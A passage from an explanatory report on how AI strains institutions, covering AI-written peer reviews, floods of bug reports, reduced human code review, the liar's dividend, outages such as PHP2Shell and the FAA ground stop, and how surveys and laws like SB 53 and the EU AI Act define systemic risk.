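Some reviewers have responded by letting AI do the reading. In November 2025, *Nature* reported on an analysis of ICLR, another leading AI conference, by Pangram Labs, whose detector Shah and Levy used. Pangram classified about 21% of some 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated, but only about 1% of some 19,500 papers.

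Detectors of AI-written text make mistakes, and AI researchers probably use AI more than historians do. An AI-generated review may also be good. But a conference that asks for four reviews and unknowingly gets two from the same chatbot has less protection than its organizers expect, because those two reviews are likely to share mistakes. For the same reason, a panel of similar models is worth only one or two independent judges.

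### False reports of security flaws

Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on. Some projects pay a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a security flaw, which gives people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot suggests. The best-known case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in January 2026 that more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. The maintainers therefore had to read at least 20 reports, on average, to find one real flaw, up from about seven. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month but still accepted reports.

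A few months later, Stenberg said he was receiving less junk, but still a great many reports, often very good ones, and was spending hours on them every day. Real flaws are worth finding, so this is a much better use of his time. But better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the workload, because maintainers have to fix real flaws after reviewing the reports.

### Twice the output and less human review

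The best record of what happens inside an organisation when it produces work faster than it can check it comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added.

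Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

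For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end of the period. The number that somebody reviewed more than doubled, from 89 to about 211, but reviewing did not keep up with the total, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

Yet the software did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the view that less human checking must lead to failure. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps much of the old reviewing had achieved little.

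He and his colleagues cautiously interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers usually undo a change because it breaks something soon and visibly. A security hole that nobody finds for three years wouldn't appear in these figures, nor would code that has become harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, which made it unusually well placed.

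Code review also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, which the company's records don't measure. If fewer people read the code, fewer may be able to repair it during an outage, especially one that also takes away their AI tools. The company could test this by giving its developers an unfamiliar fault and timing the repair.

### The argument that AI destroys institutions

Much of this evidence concerns workloads. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly that AI will ruin institutions even if people use it as its designers intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or education, more than any particular court or university. They argue that institutions survive because people learn their roles from one another, debate decisions and accept responsibility for them.

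Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They think AI damages institutional expertise even when it is right, because employees get less practice and have less to teach their successors. When it is wrong, someone has to find and repair the mistake, or it spreads. They also argue that AI hides decisions that people should make openly. If an insurer uses it to decide which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn that treatment now costs more but not whether there was a good reason. People who consult a machine instead of a colleague also have fewer chances to form the relationships that hold an institution together.

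This conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. The claim that AI does damage whether it is right or wrong doesn't account for how people use it. In the experiments on learning, some people who used AI to get explanations learned more than those without it. Consulting an outside specialist also gives a hospital's own doctors less practice, but that doesn't mean specialists destroy medicine. The insurer example is more persuasive, because even a perfectly accurate system could leave the patient without an explanation to challenge.

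Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking what Hartzog and Silbey were comparing AI with. *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (Horwitz, 2026) explains that Perlman thinks they describe institutions as they are supposed to work, not as they do. People who can't afford a lawyer would often get no help without AI, even though the help it gives is imperfect.

Horwitz finds this a fair question but thinks it partly misses the point that institutions do more than produce results. He also notes that people had been losing their commitment to institutional roles and rules for years before chatbots, so AI may be an "accelerant" of a decline already under way. That would fit the idea of accumulative risk, but it would also make AI's share of the damage very hard to measure.

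### How governments could lose touch with citizens

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a working draft hosted by the University of Toronto, describes government as a loop in which citizens send in demands and information, officials turn these into decisions, and the public responds to the results. It argues that AI can weaken each stage of this loop.

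In "congested bureaucracy", submissions that take little effort to produce overwhelm their readers. Each sender gains by submitting more, but the channel slows for everyone when all senders do so. In an "epistemic flood", false or merely plausible material appears faster than journalists and officials can check it. In "unauditable authority", an agency makes so many automated decisions, with such unreliable explanations, that courts and auditors can't review them properly. Other proposed harms include narrower public debate, more rigid beliefs, governments' reliance on AI companies' values, and citizens' loss of influence.

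Most of these problems don't require an AI system to misbehave. Even if an agency confirms that every comment on a proposed rule came from a real person, officials might misjudge public feeling, because they are used to treating a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares a lot. Kostakos describes the same loss of information in peer review.

However, they give little evidence on consultations. They argue that AI could flood public comment systems but give no count of AI-written comments. Their main example of an overloaded office is Maricopa County in Arizona, where activists, without needing AI, sent so many records requests after the 2020 election that staff had to neglect other election work.

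In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including some 7.7 million from one college student. Public consultations were thus already fragile before chatbots were widely used. Chatbots could make a flood of fake comments harder to recognise, since they can give each comment different wording and a different argument.

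### Limits, disclosure rules and AI checkers

The best reply to both papers is that institutions can change their rules. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Few honest researchers reach that limit. Curl's response was also sensible because it removed the reward for sending junk but still let anyone report a flaw.

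Courts have penalised lawyers for citing invented cases, and at least one US state now requires people to verify that the cases they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that check citations against court records. Invented citations fell during 2026, but too soon after most of these changes to show that the changes caused the decline. The decline does show that a problem can grow rapidly for a year and then shrink.

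Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that institutions everywhere will adapt. Institutions had decades to adapt to printing but may have only years to adapt to AI. They might also lose the ability to adapt, for example if the companies that profit from AI gain enough political power to block new rules. But the paper also contains a counterexample. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly chosen citizens to discuss advertisements that used fake images of public figures. The citizens recommended holding platforms responsible, parliament passed a law, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year.

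Fees and complicated forms can shorten a queue but turn away the wrong people. A company can easily pay £50 to lodge an objection, while a tenant may not be able to. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore prefer methods such as randomly selected panels, which are hard to flood because nobody can volunteer for them.

AI could also help with the checking. The AI conference AAAI tested this in 2026 by providing AI-written reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. But about half thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of a paper.

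In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms that only AI reviewers made were correct 81.8% of the time. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for an AI and a human. A journal can therefore gain a different point of view by adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, but it loses variety if it replaces the whole panel with AI reviewers.

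### Calling real evidence fake

Claiming that something is fake takes even less effort than making a fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a guilty person gains when the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording in one sentence, and journalists may then need days to prove it is real.

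*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians can win back support after a scandal by falsely calling the reports misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. The false claim won back some support when the report was written, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. It mostly failed when people had seen video of the scandal.

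It is reassuring that false denials failed against video, but this may not last. The experiments predate the spread of realistic AI video, and people may become readier to believe that a recording is fake. The false denials also did not lower participants' general trust in the media, so the experiments show how one politician can escape blame, but not that such denials gradually destroy trust in the press.

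Fakes may also reduce trust in news more widely. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain different versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left people more uncertain about what they had seen, but no more likely to believe it. People who were more uncertain also trusted news on social media less. That might be sensible, but it would weaken resilience if people also stopped believing accurate warnings during an emergency, which neither experiment tested.

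### Overload and lasting erosion

Suppose the official in the queue example receives 11 applications a week for a year and ends up with a backlog of 52. If arrivals then fall to eight a week, the backlog disappears in about six months. This is *overload*, and it does no permanent damage to the office.

Suppose the official resigns during the bad year, and an inexperienced replacement can check only seven applications a week. The queue keeps growing even after arrivals return to eight a week. This is institutional erosion, because the office can no longer do the job it once did under the same conditions. Overload could cause such erosion if volunteers gave up, new reviewers learned to approve everything without comment, or an agency kept an emergency restriction long after the surge had ended.

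The records show overload much more clearly than erosion. Charlotin's counts suggest that one source of extra work is already declining. The software company's human reviews have become less thorough, but they might recover if it hired more reviewers or produced less code. Curl has ended its bounty, which is a lasting change, but it can still find and repair flaws. To detect erosion, a journal could send its reviewers papers with planted errors every year and check whether the reviewers catch fewer of them over time, even in years with short queues.

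But overload can lower resilience before any erosion occurs. Suppose a cyberattack closes the original office for one week. If eight applications arrive each week, the official has time to check two more per week and clears the backlog in four weeks. If 9.5 arrive each week, the official has time for only half an application more, and clearing the backlog takes 19 weeks.

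## Case reports: major technology outages from 2024 to 2026

Recovering from a large outage can take far longer than the original fault lasted, as it can in a small office. Investigators and reporters can often trace an outage from the first fault to the last repair, so their accounts are good evidence of how a breakdown unfolds. But each account covers only one event, and people mostly investigate faults that spread.

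### Two shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers that ran its software. A mistake made the software look for a 21st item of data when it had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems on the same day, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

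Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage on 20 October 2025. Two automated programs that maintained the internet address of one of its databases fell out of sync and left the address blank, so other systems couldn't find the database. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. But another AWS service that relied on the database had built up such a large backlog that jobs expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Full recovery took more than 14 hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Ring doorbells and several British banks.

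Neither company traced its outage to AI. Each company's customers suffered a common-cause failure, and AWS also had a cascading failure internally. An AI model that many organisations use could also fail in both ways, but these two outages don't show how likely that is.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language used by about 70% of websites. In October 2026, organisations around the world took their websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction.

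The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at a particular point, one flaw could cause PHP to leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. The other could cause PHP to use memory that belonged to an earlier request.

A developer had seen the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and every possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. Few people understood that part of the code, and they had other work, so the repair stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays for work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure".

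AI made the problem urgent. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the programme gives free software projects access to restricted AI models. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The foundation's security staff then made the repair their top priority, eventually working through weekends. They released the repair on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

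They had planned to give the repair privately to large web hosts and publish it on 22 October. But on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. Early the next morning, another company, Chainguard, released software that already contained the repair. The foundation complained that attackers could now study the repair while most users were still waiting for it.

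Some attackers had started earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. These attackers may have stolen details of the flaws or discovered the flaws independently.

Many organisations took their services offline as a precaution. Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists banks, airlines, railways and government agencies, from Japan to Finland, that shut down services temporarily. AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) describes government closures in Europe and elsewhere. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis* also includes Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. Most of the immediate loss came from these precautions, not from successful attacks.

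Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that, the day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. By 26 October, the security company CrowdSec had seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports no mass exploitation, and no public attack tool that worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports some exploitation, but not on a large scale.

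### Was closing the websites an overreaction?

The difficulty of the attack probably did more than the closures to protect the web from mass attacks. Many servers stayed online without the repair, and no wave of mass attacks hit them.

Operators could not have known this on 21 October. A video of a working attack was in circulation, and attackers were already trying out tools written with AI. The head of threat intelligence at one security company told Greig (*Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026) that nobody had succeeded yet but that he didn't expect this to last. A site that could manage a few hours offline lost little by closing to avoid a possible takeover, but the choice was harder for a bank whose customers needed to make payments.

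People also disagree about how well the secrecy worked. Krazit describes a good process that broke down at the crucial moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the secrecy largely succeeded because the biggest hosts got the fix before most attackers knew what to look for. Both descriptions are fair, since the secret held for ten weeks and failed in the last two days, after much of the preparation was complete.

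These flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, so AI did not create them, but it exposed a weakness that came partly from having too few people to repair widely used software. In response to the emergency, the security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, and the foundation says its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw with no agreed repair. The foundation had begun hiring more security staff before the emergency.

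### The FAA ground stop

Three weeks later, a series of outages hit the United States. The largest began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where technicians were replacing old copper lines in the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control.

FAA head Bryan Bedford described the cause of the ground stop to Congress on 1 December, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had tried and failed to install a router, a device that directs data between networks, on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in the new fibre-optic line made the router hard to configure. One of them "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said.

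The installation set off a chain of events on a backup copper line, and messages flooded the network. Controllers intermittently lost radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights. The trouble affected both main and backup lines. The FAA stopped flights nationwide while technicians found the problem. It was the longest such ground stop since the attacks of September 2001.

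The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. This explanation and Bedford's could both be true, since a bad installation could have exposed a weakness in the equipment, but the remedy depends on which problem mattered more. If the technician's decision was the main mistake, the FAA needs stricter rules about when to stop an installation. If the equipment was at fault, another installation might cause the same flood even if everyone follows the rules. L3Harris has asked the router's manufacturer to change its software, and the FAA's network now has temporary protections.

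The Trump administration blamed the age of the air traffic system. This explanation is plausible, because the flood overwhelmed older equipment. But the administration was also asking Congress for much more money to replace that equipment, so it had a reason to stress its age. Nobody in these accounts says AI contributed to the failure.

### Four other outages in a week

The ground stop was on a Friday. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists four other outages between the day before and the following Wednesday. A Microsoft outage disrupted email for millions of people, and customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble reaching their money. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, lost an internal network for classified information.

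None of the operators called its outage an attack, and most blamed upgrades that went wrong. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress the outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said each had a different cause, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

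Three anonymous people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed hurried security patches, which are software changes that fix flaws. By their account, AI models had found so many flaws that organisations tried to install many patches at once, which temporarily overwhelmed their systems.

| Outage | Public explanation | Claimed link to patches for AI-found flaws |
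|---|---|---|
| FAA | A router forced onto a flawed fibre line | None specific to the FAA |
| Microsoft | Officials cited maintenance and technical changes | None specific to Microsoft |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Anonymous sources and a senator's office |
| Apple | An "internal update" | None specific to Apple |
| NSA | Officials cited maintenance and technical changes | Anonymous sources and a senator's office |

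A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked badly installed patches to outages at the NSA and banks in a statement to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. This gives the claim some support from an identifiable source. But Warner's staff may have heard the same briefings as the newspaper's sources, so the two reports may not be independent. Neither report includes a technical account from a bank or the NSA of which patch failed and how.

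Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), an unsigned fact-check, rates the newspaper's claim misleading because official explanations contradict it. The FAA's explanation does contradict it, but Chase's doesn't rule out a patch, since a hurried patch can contain a bug. Apple's "internal update" might have been a security patch or something unrelated, such as a new feature.

Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that, in his view, nobody had "fully explained anything". The FAA has since given a detailed account of its outage, but that doesn't explain what happened at the banks.

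### Could it have been a coincidence?

The likelihood of five notable outages falling in the same week by chance depends on how often such outages normally happen. If the United States averages one every two weeks, and they occur independently, the chance of five or more in a given week is about one in 5,800. If it averages two a week, the chance is about one in 19, so such a week would come two or three times a year.

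The base rate of outages depends on how serious an outage has to be to count. After a nationwide ground stop, reporters and the public probably pay more attention to failures they might otherwise overlook. A fair comparison would count outages in ordinary weeks by the same standard, including those that got little coverage.

Shared dates are also easy to mistake for a pattern. There is no sign of a connection between the FAA technicians' first failed attempt to install their router on 21 October and PHP's release of its emergency repair on the same day.

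### Could hurried patching explain several outages?

Outages with separate technical causes can still become more frequent for a shared reason, such as a rise in the number of patches. In October 2026, Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 large organisations each install 170 patches a month, and that one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage. Together they would average 0.85 serious outages a month. With 1,400 patches each, they would average seven, or 14 if less testing also doubled the risk per patch.

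Each of those outages could involve a different bug in a different system, so Clayton and Rubio could be right that the failures were separate, and the anonymous sources could also be right that pressure to patch caused several of them. A shared pressure only makes each failure more likely, which is a looser connection than in the CrowdStrike outage, where one faulty update stopped all the machines.

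The calculation probably exaggerates the rise, because Microsoft puts many fixes into one update, and an organisation can test them together. The explanation also probably doesn't apply to the FAA case. The FAA's technician may have been in a hurry, but he was replacing a communications line, not repairing a flaw that AI had found.

### Could one outage have caused the others?

The FAA outage was a cascade within the agency's own network. The week's outages as a whole would be a cascade only if there were a path for failures to spread from one operator to the next. For example, Chase might rely on a Microsoft service and lose part of its own service when Microsoft's failed. None of the accounts identifies such a path, and it is hard to see how a router problem in Arkansas could have disrupted Apple Pay.

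A smaller cascade among the banks is more plausible. ABC News says Chase's technical problems triggered delays at several other major banks. Forlini reports that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week, but does not say whether they began at Chase. The other banks may have been waiting for payments from Chase or had trouble with their own patches.

### What would settle the question

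The most useful evidence would be each operator's record of the changes it made just before its outage. The record should show whether any change was a security patch, whether AI had found the flaw it fixed, and whether staff had skipped their usual tests. If there was no security patch, hurried patching would not explain that outage, just as it does not explain the FAA's.

Records of the order in which systems failed would help identify a cascade. If Chase caused the other banks' delays, their own systems should have been working while they waited for replies from Chase, and their service should have improved once Chase recovered. Failures at those banks that began before Chase's would count against this explanation.

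Researchers could also compare organisations with similar systems that installed the same patches at different speeds. If organisations that skipped tests had more outages per patch, haste would probably be part of the problem. If they had the same number per patch, the large number of patches alone might explain the rise. If outages returned to their usual rate while patching stayed heavy, coincidence would be a more likely explanation, although organisations might also have learned to install patches more safely.

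So far, no single explanation accounts for all of the week's outages. The FAA outage seems unrelated to AI. Hurried patching is the best available explanation for the bank and NSA outages, but it rests on second-hand reports. The causes at Microsoft and Apple remain unclear. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also describes a mixture of causes, including routine upgrades, hurried repairs, hackers and AI-assisted attacks. However, its examples of the last two are separate incidents, such as attacks on supermarket refrigerators in Europe.

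### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even if patches caused none of the November outages, AI has made it much easier to find flaws than to fix them. Arun Sundararajan, a professor of technology, told ABC News that the "detection system" has improved dramatically but the "correction system" has not sped up equally.

A fix can take a long time even when everyone agrees it is urgent, because someone has to work out what else it might break. PHP's flaws were in code that almost every request uses. After the developers wrote a fix, thousands of organisations still had to install it, and each had to consider how it would affect its own programs.

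The extra work also takes people away from other tasks. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. PHP's security team published details of 15 flaws between July and mid-October, and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but people still make every decision and work on every patch. The PHP Foundation can't easily hire 1,000 contractors, although far more organisations depend on its software than on any one bank's.

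Overloaded staff have to choose between installing a patch without enough testing, which may cause an outage, and waiting, which may let an attacker use the flaw. Better AI could make both risks worse by finding more flaws for defenders to repair and helping attackers exploit the ones that remain.

### Could a difficult period leave systems stronger?

A more hopeful view is that the flaws were already there, and defenders are better off knowing about them. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did. The dates partly support this, since Calif and OpenAI reported the problem 67 days before the first attempts that Arghire describes, but an attacker could have found it earlier without anyone noticing.

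Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Forlini that he expects the number of discoveries and patches to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems. He compares this to closing a bridge to fix a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. If he is right, an outage caused by a patch may be part of the disruption involved in becoming safer.

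Many systems are never patched. Greig cites a survey by VirusTotal, a security service, that found about 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used versions that the PHP project no longer updates, though not all of these were necessarily open to attack. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

A published repair can make systems without it less safe, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 servers share a flaw, and that before AI each had a 1% chance of a successful attack in a year, for an expected loss of one server. Attackers with AI raise that chance to 20%, so the expected loss is 20 servers if defenders do nothing. If defenders publish a repair and half the servers receive it, attackers may learn enough from it to raise the chance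 for the rest to 30%. The expected loss is then 15 servers.

In this example, publishing the patch is the right decision, but the servers are still less safe than before AI. Organisations that maintain their systems become safer, while those that neglect them become more exposed. A town whose water company installs every patch could still be vulnerable if its clinic runs ten-year-old software.

The number of flaws discovered will fall only if people fix old ones faster than new ones appear. AI-written code could add new flaws, though AI could also find some of them before release. VandeHei and Allen say officials and AI experts expect the disruption to last for months. If Steinhauer is right, later audits of well-maintained software should find fewer serious flaws, and patching should cause fewer outages. If audits keep finding just as many, the difficult period may not end on its own.

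### Faults that nobody hears about

Case reports show little about how often similar faults stay small. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of FAA sites without disrupting air traffic control. If so, the Arkansas installation was a rare exception, but even one such disruption in thousands of upgrades may be too many when it can stop flights across the country.

Another router had caused trouble in Texas a few weeks earlier, but flights continued. The Texas fault might have received little attention if the Arkansas fault had not stopped the country's flights. It would be useful to know why only the Arkansas fault spread. Perhaps the Texas line was sound, the local equipment could handle the messages, or someone switched the router off sooner.

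Organisations install enormous numbers of patches, and most cause no outage that outsiders notice. A study limited to the November failures would miss evidence of resilience, including patches that prevented an attack and failures that staff caught during testing or reversed within minutes.

These cases also cannot show whether resilience is falling. CrowdStrike's update, the blank address at AWS and the FAA's router put different systems under different kinds of stress, so their recovery times are not comparable. The FAA has stopped flights nationwide only three times in 25 years, which is too few to reveal a trend. Researchers could learn more from the FAA's smaller faults if it recorded how far each one spread and how long technicians took to contain it.

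## How experts, regulators and companies assess the risk

Few organisations keep detailed records of their small faults, but governments and companies still have to decide what to guard against. They rely on expert opinion, legal definitions and lists of indicators. These differ greatly in how well they capture harm that builds up slowly.

### A catalogue of systemic risks

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) gathered expert opinion from academic publications for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They used *systemic risk* as European AI law does, to mean roughly a large-scale threat to a whole society or economy. They note that in finance the term usually means the possible collapse of an entire financial system through connected failures.

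The team first tried two sets of search terms in three academic databases. About 25% of the results for exact phrases such as "systemic risk" and "societal harm" were relevant, compared with 13% for a looser search, so the team chose the exact phrases. Three reviewers then screened 1,781 documents by title and abstract, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86. The team did a rapid review of these and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

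Uuk and colleagues' categories of systemic risk from AI include discrimination, economic disruption, damage to democracy, environmental harm and loss of control over AI. They list the categories alphabetically and do not judge whether any of the risks is plausible, or how likely or severe it is. They conclude that systemic risks from AI tend to be "cumulative rather than sudden events".

That is at most indirect support for the accumulative hypothesis, because it describes how academics write about AI rather than how AI affects a society. It also isn't fully independent, since Kasirzadeh is one of the paper's eight authors. The search would also have missed much of the most relevant evidence. Its terms did not include "resilience", "dependence" or "deskilling", so a study of doctors who perform worse after months of using AI would appear only if it also used a phrase such as "societal impact".

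### What rankings can and can't show

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and other fields rated the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. The experts also chose the single risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth.

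AI ranks eighth for one year and 30th for two because the rankings are based on different questions. Respondents chose the most likely cause of a crisis in 2026 for the first ranking and rated the severity of each risk for the second. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause, but a small group of very worried people can be enough to put a risk in the top ten on that question, while everyone else's low ratings keep it near the bottom on severity.

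The categories also overlap. Misinformation ranked second over two years and cyber insecurity sixth, and AI contributes to both. Someone worried about AI-written propaganda might rate misinformation high and AI low, so AI's 30th place probably understates concern about its everyday effects.

A ranking also treats each risk as separate, so experts could rate misinformation and cyberattacks correctly and still miss the danger of both happening together. It doesn't show whether the fifth and 30th risks had nearly the same average score or very different ones. The experts answered in 2025, before the wave of software flaws found by AI.

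In the Bank of England's twice-yearly Systemic Risk Survey, executives at financial firms describe in their own words the risks that would do most damage to the UK financial system. In 2025 they most often named geopolitical risk and cyberattacks. This format lets them raise dangers the Bank had not thought of, but an executive who writes "cyberattack" may or may not have AI in mind.

Both surveys would be more informative if they included questions whose answers could later be checked against events. For example, experts could estimate the chance that, before 2030, a failure at one AI supplier will stop card payments in a large country for a day. Researchers could then check which experts had been right about similar questions.

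### An assessment of environmental risks

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) is a literature review with six interviews, so it doesn't show what experts in general believe, although its title page calls it an "expert assessment". Schön and colleagues interviewed two people about each of three sectors (farming, oil and gas, and waste management) and used the interviews as illustrations.

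They look beyond the electricity and water that data centres use to the ways AI changes other industries. They start with conditions such as weak regulation and the concentration of power in a few companies, then describe mechanisms that make environmental harm worse. One is the *rebound effect*, in which making an activity more efficient leads people to do more of it. If AI makes an oil field cheaper to run, for instance, its owner may pump more oil. Another is *path dependence*, in which past investments make later changes expensive.

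Schön and colleagues say these mechanisms could weaken social and ecological resilience. But they did not measure resilience, and one author selected the sources without a systematic protocol. They do cite figures on AI's direct footprint, including a 51% rise in Google's emissions from 2019 to 2024, despite more efficient equipment and more renewable energy. The rise shows that growth added more emissions than these improvements saved, but not that the improvements caused the growth, as a rebound effect would require.

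### What the law counts as a large-scale risk

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines *catastrophic risk* as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

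In the earlier hypothetical, a faulty update made the AI model used by a city's five hospitals misread brain scans. Even if this led to 500 deaths over two years, it would not be a catastrophe under SB 53. A court might treat the faulty update as a single incident, but misreading a scan is not among the kinds of AI behavior the law lists.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition but ties it to what a model can do. Systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25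 arithmetic operations. The threshold in California's law is ten times higher, at 10^26.

Harms that build up slowly could meet the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk if they came from a model's advanced capabilities. The same harms would not count if they came from an older, simpler model that thousands of offices depended on. The Act's introductory text also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, but that chain reaction starts from "a particular event" rather than from harms that build up slowly.

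The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules. They cover ordinary AI tools but mostly require assessing one system at a time, so each hospital's software could pass even if all the hospitals depended on the same supplier.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the Act. It singles out four risks that they must always assess:

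- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- loss of control over AI
- AI-assisted cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code mentions compounding or cascading effects as something to consider. A company could therefore study how its model affects resilience, but it has much more freedom to decide that the matter isn't important. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Signatories promise to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and these reports will help with sudden failures but not with a gradual loss of skill. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce developers' duties with fines.

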